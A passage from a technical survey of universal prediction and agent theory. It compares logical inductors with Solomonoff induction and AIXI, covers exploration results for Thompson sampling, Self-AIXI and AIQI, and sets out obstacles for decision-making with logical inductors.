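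The advantage of $P_\infty$ is limited to unusual data, such as a completion of Peano arithmetic, which no program can print. On any single computable sequence, $M$ already has a finite total loss, so $P_\infty$ can save at most a finite number of bits. The second theorem therefore doesn't help someone who wants to forecast the weather from computable models.

### What a logical inductor approximates

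Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as "a computable approximation to a normalized probability distribution" that dominates the universal semimeasure $M$. The daily prices are the approximation, and their limit $P_\infty$ is the distribution, which no program can calculate. $P_\infty$ differs from $M$, exceeding it by arbitrarily large factors on some strings. Unlike AIXI, it contains no actions or rewards.

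*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* proves that the dominant semimeasures form a strictly larger class than Solomonoff's, even among semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that the dominant semimeasures outside Solomonoff's class have the same optimality properties. A different predictor can therefore match Solomonoff's guarantee, as a logical inductor does in the limit.

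If we rescale $M$'s forecasts so that they sum to 1, the result is still limit-computable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that it still dominates $M$. So anyone who wants only a computable approximation to a normalised distribution that dominates $M$ can use rescaled $M$, which is simpler than a logical inductor. The main reason to prefer a logical inductor is that it also assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves those probabilities before proofs are available.

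### Differences in how the two work

| | Solomonoff's predictor | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | programs that forecast the bits | traders that react to prices |
| Cause of a change in forecast | a new bit, through Bayes' rule | new proofs and new trades |
| Its own forecasts | no program in the mixture can calculate them | it prices sentences about them |
| Computability | forecasts are limit-computable | daily prices are computable, their limit is limit-computable |
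| Guarantee | finite total loss on every computable sequence | $n$th sentence priced well on day $n$, once $n$ is large enough |

A program in Solomonoff's mixture has to forecast the whole sequence, and it loses weight whenever it gives the actual bit a low probability, whereas a trader can bet on one small fact and ignore everything else. For example, suppose a slow calculation can only output 0, 1 or 2, and the market prices these results at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and later pay out exactly $1, making 20 cents whatever the result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day $n$ for the $n$th such calculation tends to 1. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

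Garrabrant and colleagues hope that this division of labour will be useful in practice. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning, where such "ensemble methods" often work well. The group suggests building a market for a limited subject, with a collection of very fast traders and a standard optimisation method to find roughly stable prices. In 2016, they wrote that whether such a system would succeed "remains to be tested". The success of ensemble methods is only weak evidence that it would, because an ensemble can simply average its experts' forecasts, while a market also has to find prices at which the traders' orders balance.

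**Reasoning about itself.** On the diagonal sequence built against $M$ itself, $M$ loses at least one bit per symbol. This does not contradict its loss bound, because no program can print that sequence. A logical inductor's prices are computable, so sentences about them are ordinary sentences about a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an introspection theorem about claims such as "the price of this sentence today is between 0.3 and 0.5". As the sequence of such claims continues, the price of the claim tends to 1 if the sentence's price is 0.4, and to 0 if it is 0.7. The theorem gives no guarantee when the sentence's price is extremely close to 0.3 or 0.5.

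This self-knowledge does not make the forecasts more accurate on paradoxical sentences. The inductor also loses about one bit per sentence on the earlier sentences about their own prices when the threshold is one half. Its advantage is that it can describe its own situation correctly to within a small margin.

**Computability.** A logical inductor is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not, but each has variants for which the reverse is true. Speed priors are computable relatives of Solomonoff's predictor. The logical inductor's market would become uncomputable if it admitted every computable trader, however slow, because no program can list exactly the traders that always finish. The more important difference is that Solomonoff's theory ignores how long calculations take, while logical induction is about what to believe before a calculation has finished.

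$M$'s bound limits prediction errors but not the time needed to compute a forecast. The theorems about logical inductors concern the probabilities assigned by a given day. One of them, preemptive learning, applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down. If the probability of each sentence in the sequence will reach at least 0.9 on some later day, then for large $n$ the probability of the $n$th sentence is already close to 0.9 or higher on day $n$. But these theorems don't limit the errors made before $n$ is large enough, whereas $M$'s bound covers every symbol from the first.

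### Conditioning on observations

A logical inductor can take in a new fact in two ways. The deductive process can add the fact to its list, after which the traders react, or we can condition on the fact. The conditional price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is the price of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 1, because early prices may be incoherent. Without the cap, a price of 0.12 for "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and 0.01 for $\psi$ would give a conditional probability of 1,200%.

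Despite such oddities, *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, whose axioms include that sentence. Suppose "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 30 cents and $\psi$ costs 50 cents, so the price of $\phi$ conditional on $\psi$ is 60 cents. A trader can buy one share of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and sell 0.6 shares of $\psi$, at no net cost. If $\psi$ is false, both are worthless. If $\psi$ is true, the trader gains 40 cents when $\phi$ is true and loses 60 cents when it is false, as if it had bought $\phi$ for 60 cents. Any trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore be converted, with some technical repairs, into one that exploited the original prices.

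The theorem also covers conditioning on one more sentence each day, provided a polynomial-time program can write down the sentences. One can therefore start with an inductor that has no axioms and condition it on Peano arithmetic one axiom at a time, which does not work for $M$. The theorem does not cover conditioning on whatever a camera records, because there may be no such program that generates the recordings. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some symbols could stand for bits in a webcam image and others for mathematical sentences, so that one inductor could learn about both, but they leave the details to later work. The bound on the limit's log loss does apply to the webcam's bits, since it holds for every string.

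### Must beliefs change by Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule requires that, after learning $\psi$ and nothing else, a person's new probability for $\phi$ equals their old conditional probability for $\phi$ given $\psi$. Solomonoff's predictor always follows this rule, but a logical inductor's prices generally do not. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) explains why conditioning alone cannot describe mathematical learning. Someone who comes to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent can condition on that claim and discard every possibility in which it is false. But people also change their minds about mathematics by thinking for longer, for example by working out more digits of π. A perfect Bayesian would learn nothing from that calculation because it is already certain of the digits.

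The best-known argument for Bayes' rule is a Dutch book devised by David Lewis, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the conditional price is 60%, as above, but the bettor plans to price $\phi$ at 70 cents if $\psi$ is true. A bookie makes the free trade described above. If $\psi$ is true, the bookie sells a share of $\phi$ for 70 cents and is 10 cents ahead whether or not $\phi$ is true. If $\psi$ is false, the bookie loses nothing. Adding a small side bet on $\psi$ guarantees a profit in both cases.

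The bookie has to know today how the bettor will set the later price. A logical inductor only has to withstand polynomial-time traders, and they often cannot know this. Where a trader can predict a change, the price has to reflect it in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's price of the $n$th sentence in a sequence approaches the inductor's own expectation of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. For example, the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 may cost 10 cents now and will end at $0 or $1. The inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to its ending at $1, so the expected later price is also about 10 cents, even though the actual price will change.

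The researcher Abram Demski argued in an online talk that the lesson of logical induction applies beyond mathematics. He connected it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that rational people may change their probabilities without becoming certain of any new fact. Under Jeffrey's rule, someone can move a claim from 50% to 90%, say after a glimpse in poor light, and then adjust their other beliefs to fit. Demski concedes that an unexplained jump to 90% goes against Bayesian intuition, and prefers an equivalent version called virtual evidence, in which the person judges that the glimpse was nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That judgment also moves 50% to 90%. His later essay *Radical Probabilism* presents logical induction as one specific way to fill in Jeffrey's theory, which had included little about algorithms.

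Mercury's orbit is an example in favour of this view. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's theory did not account for the orbit, and when Einstein's theory did, they counted the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian would have considered Einstein's theory from the start and raised its probability as soon as the observations came in. A logical inductor can find new patterns in old data, because traders that start later can still use that data. But Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a logical inductor "invents" theories only by brute force, going through all polynomial-time methods, so it does not explain how Einstein found his.

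A Bayesian might reply that this needs no new theory of rationality, because one could reserve some probability for the hypothesis "my assumptions are wrong" and raise it when the other hypotheses predict badly. Demski objects that this hypothesis makes no predictions. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the data, and here there is no such number. One could create one, for instance by having the hypothesis treat the data as coin flips, but it would then be an ordinary hypothesis that the data are coin flips.

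Whether a logical inductor counts as rational also depends on which bookies it must be safe from. A bookie with much more computing power could simulate it, see how its prices were about to change, and win money from it without limit, so it fails a standard that requires safety from every computable bookie. But no computable reasoner meets this standard on sentences about its own announced prices, because a bookie that can run the reasoner first can always bet on the winning side. Solomonoff's predictor escapes such a bookie only because no program can calculate its forecasts. The case for Bayes' rule is therefore strongest for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A reasoner that has to bet before it has finished calculating can change its prices without following Bayes' rule and still not give any polynomial-time trader an unlimited profit, as logical inductors do. This does not show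 that every good reasoner of this kind must break Bayes' rule.

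## Proofs about acting on a universal prediction

An agent that predicts almost perfectly can still act badly, because its own actions determine which data it sees. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she forecasts, but a commuter who always takes the motorway never finds out how long the coast road takes. If he wrongly believes it takes two hours, the mistake causes no forecasting errors, because he only forecasts the motorway.

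AIXI has the same problem. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it acts. (The value is an average of future rewards that gives later rewards less weight. It lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.) But Leike and Hutter point out that this theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes, so AIXI may forever misjudge actions it never takes.

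### Why AIXI stops exploring

Suppose a left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while a right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent gives each cycle's reward 90% of the weight of the previous one. Pulling left forever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the right lever and it gives 1, the agent keeps pulling it, for a value of 1. If it gives 0, the agent returns to the left lever after one cycle without reward, for a value of 0.45. Trying the right lever is worthwhile only if the probability that it always gives 1 is above 1/11, or about 9%.

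An agent that puts this probability at 5% pulls left. Pulling left reveals nothing about the right lever, so the probability stays at 5% and the agent pulls left forever. If the right lever does pay, the agent earns half of what it could, although it made the best choice given its beliefs.

AIXI considers infinitely many possibilities of this kind. For every number $k$, there is a computable environment in which the right lever starts to give reward only in cycle $k$. An agent that does well in all of them has to keep trying the lever forever. But each failed attempt eliminates the environments in which the lever would already have given reward, and the total weight of the remaining ones shrinks towards zero, until it is too small to justify another attempt. The agent then does badly in every environment where the lever starts to give reward after the agent's last attempt.

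An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in the class. Laurent Orseau proved in papers from 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute this to the discounting of future rewards, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough, so it keeps the biases of its initial weights.

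### The dogmatic prior and AIXI's claim to optimality

A bad choice of universal machine makes the problem much worse. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, introduced earlier, puts most of the weight on an environment $\nu$ that behaves like a universal mixture $\xi$ until the agent departs from a chosen policy $\pi$, and then gives reward 0 forever. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because it can approximate $\xi$ from below and compute $\pi$, so $\nu$ is one of the environments that AIXI averages over. With a small threshold $\varepsilon$, say 0.01, the new mixture is

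$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

The mixture is still universal because every environment keeps a positive weight. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value in the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ whenever the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above 0.01.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns 1/3 per cycle on average, while random guessing earns 1/2.

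The same change of weights would hardly affect a predictor. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so switching from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ would add at most $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits to the predictor's total log loss.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. AIXI gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that, when the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure's machine is chosen to suit it.

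For an agent that cares only about the first $m$ cycles, Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes every policy optimal. Each of its programs begins with $m$ extra bits, which scramble the agent's $m$ actions before the rest of the program reads them. AIXI averages over all settings of these bits, so every sequence of actions has the same expected rewards. This machine is less worrying than the dogmatic prior because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and because it no longer makes every policy optimal if the agent's lifetime increases.

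We could try to exclude such machines by requiring a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a natural weighting of machines based on how long a program each needs to simulate another, but he found that the stationary distribution he wanted doesn't exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

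The negative results have an important exception. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to every state. The Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all such environments is asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. The dogmatic prior depends on a punishment that never ends, which no environment in this class contains.

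### Thompson sampling explores, but also walks into traps

AIXI chooses the action that is best on average over all environments, so the threat in a heavily weighted environment can outweigh everything else. Thompson sampling, as in the games described earlier, acts optimally for one randomly drawn environment at a time. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps each draw for an effective horizon, the time that contains nearly all the weight it gives to future rewards. If each reward has 90% of the weight of the one before, the first 44 cycles contain 99% of the weight.

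Their theorem applies to any countable class of environments to which the agent gives positive weights. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_t)\bigr] \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history at time $t$, $V^*_\mu$ is the best achievable value and $V^{\pi_T}_\mu$ is the value of Thompson sampling. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any fixed amount tends to zero.

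No dogmatic prior can prevent this convergence, because the theorem holds for all positive weights. If the punishing environment has 100/101 of the weight, about one draw in 101 comes from the rest of the mixture. If a different action is optimal in the drawn environment, the agent takes it, and the first positive reward afterwards rules out the punishing environment. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the rest of the mixture has a weight of $10^{-30}$, the agent may need around $10^{30}$ draws before it first departs from the policy.

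The guarantee also allows infinitely many mistakes. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 1/2 per cycle, and a two-step detour might lead to something better from some unknown cycle onwards. In the true environment it never does, but the agent keeps drawing environments in which the detour succeeds, infinitely often but less and less frequently. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent completes the detour because it is following the policy for the environment it drew. With the same 90% weighting, the gap at that moment is at least 0.045, so gaps of this size keep recurring even though their probability tends to zero.

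A more serious objection is that an agent can reduce the gap to zero by falling into a trap, a state where every action earns 0 forever, because every policy is optimal from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent may even have to enter possible traps, because any of them could contain a large reward. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, which explores when it expects to gain enough information, takes risks that it calculates will probably lose it a lot of reward.

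Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result for environments where recovery is possible. They assume that the value lost by following the worst policy up to some time and then switching to the best tends to zero as the switch comes later. If the discounting also meets some mild conditions, the agent's average reward per cycle approaches that of the best policy. The assumption is very strong if the agent always looks the same distance ahead, because recovery then has to get faster and faster. It is more plausible if the effective horizon grows, though the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age.

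Even without traps, exploration can lose more reward than it gains. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 cycles, an agent that stays with the first lever loses 1 in total compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the right one, and loses about 500. AIXI's limited exploration is therefore right if the aim is the highest average reward over its initial beliefs, but a fault if the agent must eventually do well in whatever environment it is in.

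### Self-AIXI plans one step and predicts the rest

Thompson sampling must still find an optimal policy for each environment it draws, which takes a long planning search. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI, which avoids this search. Like AIXI, it keeps a mixture $\xi$ over environments. It also keeps a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. For each possible action, it calculates the value of taking that action now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value.

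In the earlier example with 4 actions, AIXI considers $64^{10}$ branches to look ten cycles ahead, while Self-AIXI needs only four averages, one per action. It can estimate them by sampling because it doesn't have to find the best later actions. Simulating 1,000 futures per action takes 40,000 simulated cycles and gives each estimate a standard error of at most 0.016. The agent is still uncomputable if $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are universal mixtures, because no algorithm can sample from them exactly.

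A one-step improvement can lead to a good long-term policy because, as the agent starts choosing better actions, $\zeta$ learns to predict them, which changes the value of the steps leading up to them. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) write that Catt and colleagues' attempt to prove asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, a criticism they credit to Wyeth. They repair the proof by having the agent choose a random action with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle.

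The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture over environments includes the true environment and the mixture over policies includes the agent's actual policy. Under this condition, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value eventually stays below some $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$. Reflective oracles provide mixtures that satisfy the condition.

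The agent needs the random actions because good prediction on its usual path doesn't imply good prediction elsewhere. Suppose there are two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, so each action has probability at least 0.05. Any sequence of three actions then has probability at least 1 in 8,000. If the agent's overall prediction error is below one in ten million, Kim and Lee's inequality limits the expected error along any three-step departure to 0.0016. Without random actions, a departure could have probability zero, and the inequality would give no limit.

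### AIQI predicts its rewards without modelling the world

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, doesn't model the environment either. It predicts only its return, a discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ cycles. From these predictions it computes the expected return of each action. It then takes a random action with probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return.

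Returns arrive late. If $H = 3$, the return of cycle 7 consists of the rewards from cycles 7, 8 and 9, so the agent knows it when it acts in cycle 10. The return of cycle 8 also includes the reward of cycle 10, which hasn't arrived yet. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn. One learns from the returns of cycles 1, 4 and 7 to predict that of cycle 10, a second uses cycles 2, 5 and 8 to predict cycle 11, and so on. Each is a Bayesian mixture that also conditions on the full history of actions and percepts. AIQI rounds each return down to one of $M$ levels to keep the number of possible returns finite.

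Kim and Lee prove that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings make AIQI's gap eventually stay at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the usual 90% weighting, their conditions require a horizon of 66 cycles, at least 104 predictors, at least 1,000 levels of return, and a random action at most once in 1,000 cycles on average. As with Self-AIXI, each mixture must contain the truth, here the actual distribution of returns under AIQI's own behaviour. The theorem doesn't bound how long the gap takes to settle at or below $\varepsilon$.

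This guarantee is stronger than any AIXI can have. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that, for any limit below 1/4, no deterministic policy can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below it in every computable environment. The theorem doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI randomises. Kim and Lee also show that several AIQI agents meeting the conditions converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

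Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI becomes optimal from another player's records if any policy can, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to do so. Suppose two correct actions in a row earn 1, a correct first action followed by a wrong one earns 0, and any other first action earns 0.3. The agent learns by watching a player who, after a correct first action, gets the second one right only 15% of the time. AIQI therefore values a correct first action at 0.15 and chooses a different one for the sure 0.3. An agent that models the environment can learn from the same records that two correct actions earn 1.

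They also tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns by context tree weighting, an efficient average over models that look only at recent bits. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict percepts and then plans by sampling possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card poker game and a 4-by-4 grid. Over eight runs of each task, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three, given the same limited computing time.

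This comparison favours AIQI-CTW, the agent that needs less computation, because it ran for 100,000 cycles while MC-AIXI-CTW stopped after 10,000. To save time, Kim and Lee also limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 40 simulations per decision in the grid, and they acknowledge that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The theorem doesn't explain AIQI-CTW's success. In the experiments the number of predictors equals the horizon, but the proof requires more, and nobody has shown that the context trees contain the true distribution of returns.

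### When the environment can read the agent's program

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. The other agents above are also separate from their environments, but a real agent is a physical machine that other parts of the world can inspect.

A precommitment game shows how this can matter. Before the first cycle, a scanner reads the agent's program and works out whether it will take a coin worth 1 in cycle 2. In cycle 1, the agent gets a reward of 10 if the program will leave the coin and nothing otherwise. A trivial program that always leaves the coin earns 10.

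AIXI*tl* loses this game. In cycle 2 the first reward is already in the past and taking the coin adds 1, so AIXI*tl* takes it, provided one of its candidate programs can justify claiming the higher reward. The scanner predicts this, so the first reward is 0 and the total is 1. Knowing the rules doesn't help, because the game, written as an environment program, contains a copy of AIXI*tl* and pays 0 in cycle 1 whatever action it later receives. Taking the coin is the best action in that environment. The trivial program earns more because it faces a different environment program, one that contains a copy of the trivial program.

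The theorem about AIXI*tl* still holds, because it compares what programs would earn from the same history onwards in the same mixture of environments. It doesn't cover rewards that depend on which program is making the choice. To win, an agent would have to commit to a choice before the scan, but AIXI*tl* chooses afresh in every cycle. This exact game can't be played with AIXI, because no computable scanner can calculate what AIXI will do.

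### One universal distribution over actions and percepts

An obvious way to put the agent into its own world model is to treat its actions as more data. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its own actions count as evidence. Suppose program A predicts that the agent always pulls left, and program B gives left and right equal probability. When the agent pulls left, A's weight doubles relative to B's before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, actions are only inputs, so the pull alone would not change the weights.

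Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in an extremely simple environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule because a short program expresses it. But for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability of the correct percept doesn't converge to 1. The probability it gives to all the correct percepts so far tends to zero, while AIXI's mixture always gives them at least a fixed positive probability, so the joint mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's.

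Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends rather than to the wrong percept. If we rescale the forecasts to sum to 1, the mixture learns every deterministic computable environment that never ends, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to noisy environments, but the question is open.

The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and the sequence that causes trouble is uncomputable. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so the result is only limited evidence against it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just a pattern of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model may assume too little to be a useful theory of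 intelligence.

### Agents that expect others to resemble them

Meulemans and colleagues treat the link between an agent's actions and its world as useful information. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. Two copies of the same program have a shorter description than two unrelated programs, so weighting universes by simplicity favours those that contain similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this weighting, the agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

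This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent of yours, defecting always earns more. An embedded agent may instead believe that a similar agent will make the same choice with 90% probability. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for defecting. Cooperation is better whenever the probability is above 5/7.

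This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action, and since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that is part of its world should use this evidence. A causal theorist can accept that the choices are correlated and still object that cooperating doesn't change what the copy does.

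Their convergence theorem again requires a grain of truth. Given this, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including those about itself. They need further conditions to reach an equilibrium based on the actual similarities between agents. This is because, as with AIXI, experience corrects predictions of what the agents do, but an agent that never cooperates may stay wrong about what would happen if it did.

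Meulemans and colleagues also prove that there is a predictor that supplies the grain of truth. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. It covers all computable universes as well as those containing agents that use the predictor itself, and it is an alternative to reflective oracles. By the diagonal argument, a predictor that covers every computable universe can't itself be computable.

### What an approximation inherits

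More computing power would not remove these faults. Under the dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow a policy of predicting only every third bit correctly, following that policy has a value of about 0.33, and departing from it has a value of at most 0.01. A computable agent that always comes within 0.3 of the best value under this prior must therefore follow the bad policy too.

Averaging over a smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily help. The construction above needs a class that contains its own mixture, and many smaller classes don't contain theirs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* avoids this requirement by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures and giving the copy most of the weight. This works on any smaller class that includes the punishing copies, but some classes, such as the ergodic Markov decision processes, leave them out.

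A faster AIXI*tl* would still lose the precommitment game, because the agent loses by correctly working out that the coin is worth taking. Thompson sampling and random actions improve exploration by making the agent take actions that AIXI would reject. The agent may then find rewards that AIXI would miss, but it may also enter traps.

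## Attempts to make decisions with logical inductors

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences but does not choose actions. It also cannot direct its own calculations because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, it does not "think about what to think about". For example, someone who needs to know by tonight whether a particular cipher is secure cannot make the logical induction algorithm (LIA) spend more time on that question.

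The theory also doesn't explain how to reason from a false mathematical premise, such as "if 91 were prime". A conditional price is the ratio of two prices, and after the premise is refuted, both tend to zero and their ratio may be meaningless. An agent that runs a fixed program needs this kind of reasoning to make decisions, because its choice is the result of a calculation. If the program outputs "left", the sentence "the program outputs right" is mathematically false, but the agent has to estimate what would follow from it to compare the two actions.

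### Five dollars or ten

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to use conditional expectations. Each day, for every available action, the agent looks up the inductor's expected reward given that "this agent takes this action today", then takes the action with the highest value. This is evidential decision theory with probabilities from a logical inductor.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tried this agent on a trivial problem. Every day it can take either $5, for a reward of 0.5, or $10, for a reward of 1. He showed that with at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking the $5.

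In his construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It uses conditional contracts, bets that become void if their condition turns out false, to hold the expected reward for taking $5 at about 0.5, which is accurate, and the expected reward for taking $10 at about 0, which is wrong. The agent therefore takes the $5. The accurate bets break even and the wrong ones become void, so the trader can do the same the next day.

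A better-informed trader can't profit from the mistake. It could buy shares in "the agent takes $10 and gets a reward of 1" for almost nothing, but they pay out only if the agent takes the $10, and it always takes the $5. The price of "the agent takes $10" therefore also tends to zero, which makes the conditional estimate very sensitive to small price changes. If the price of "the agent takes $10" is 0.1 cents, raising the price of "the agent takes $10 and gets a reward of 1" from 0.01 to 0.1 cents moves the estimate from 0.1 to 1.

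Sam Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that this game has a simple fix. The agent's code can be used to prove that taking $10 gives a reward of 1, so an inductor whose prices respected every proof found so far would get the estimate right. But the agent is meant for problems where it can't find such a proof in time and has to generalise from experience. Another commenter asked whether the problem comes only from the unusually rich trader. Eisenstat answered that the market's behaviour is too hard to analyse precisely, so researchers have to consider the worst case.

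### Forcing the agent to explore

The standard fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant's version uses the agent's own prices to make these trials unpredictable. If the price of "the agent takes $5" is below 1%, the agent takes the $5, and likewise for the $10. Otherwise it compares expected rewards as before. It therefore takes the action with the lower expected reward only when the price of the sentence saying it will do so is below 1%. As with the earlier sentences about their own prices, this price settles near the threshold. The agent takes the action on about 1% of days, and the traders can't predict which ones.

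The conditional contracts for the $10 now sometimes pay out, so a trader that undervalues them loses money. Garrabrant states that the agent converges to taking the $10 on all but about 1% of days. More exactly, the share of days on which it has taken the $5 keeps returning to about 1% or less. Exploration costs an average of 5 cents per choice.

Exploration does much more harm in other problems. If one action destroys the agent, exploring it 1% of the time gives a 63% chance of destruction within 100 choices. Reducing the rate over time doesn't remove the problem. If the agent explores at random with probability $1/n$ on day $n$, it still tries every action infinitely often, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually. If the probability is $1/n^2$ instead, the agent may survive, but it explores only finitely often and may never correct a bad estimate.

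An agent can also learn the wrong policy from exploration, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Suppose the agent takes either $5 or $10, and also receives a bonus of $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days usually earns $5 + $99 = $104, while one that takes the $10 on 99% of days usually earns $10 + $1 = $11. But the inductor can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever action the agent tries, and taking the $10 earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and loses almost all of the bonus.

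For the same reason, Garrabrant's agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent benefits from them.

Ordinary learning algorithms share this weakness. In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience how much each action is worth. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such agents in environments that respond to the agent's policy. They proved that an agent can converge to a policy only if every action it takes under that policy is optimal, given how the environment responds to that policy. Taking the $5 fails this condition, since an agent that the inductor expects to take the $5 would earn $5 more by taking the $10.

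### Information the agent would do better to ignore

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent then takes $5 or $10. If the coin landed heads, the agent also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 after tails.

The best policy is to take $5 after tails and $10 after heads, which earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, or $57.50 on average. But once the agent has seen tails, it can no longer get the bonus, so it takes the $10. After seeing heads, it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, so it takes the $10 again and earns only $10 either way. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player benefits from sometimes acting the same way with a strong hand and a weak one.

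Updateless decision theory solves the problem for a Bayesian agent, which chooses a whole policy using its beliefs from before the coin toss. A logical inductor has no such fixed starting beliefs. Its prices change through calculation as well as observation, so returning to very early prices would discard what it has learned about mathematics.

An agent that can foresee this loss would want to rewrite itself to follow a different rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time instead of changing them in this way. It sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory with expected utility maximisation. Löb's theorem, which also underlies the troll bridge problem below, was an obstacle in earlier work on agents that must prove their actions safe.

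### Asymptotic decision theory

Researchers working on logical inductors developed asymptotic decision theory in late 2016 to avoid forced exploration. It replaces the condition "if this agent takes this action" with an **embedder**, a program that describes the decision problem and has a slot for the agent. One can put any strategy into the slot and calculate its reward. The reward for an action the agent didn't take is then a mathematical fact, and a trader that keeps mispricing it loses money. In the choice between $5 and $10, the agent can evaluate "always take $10" without ever taking the $10.

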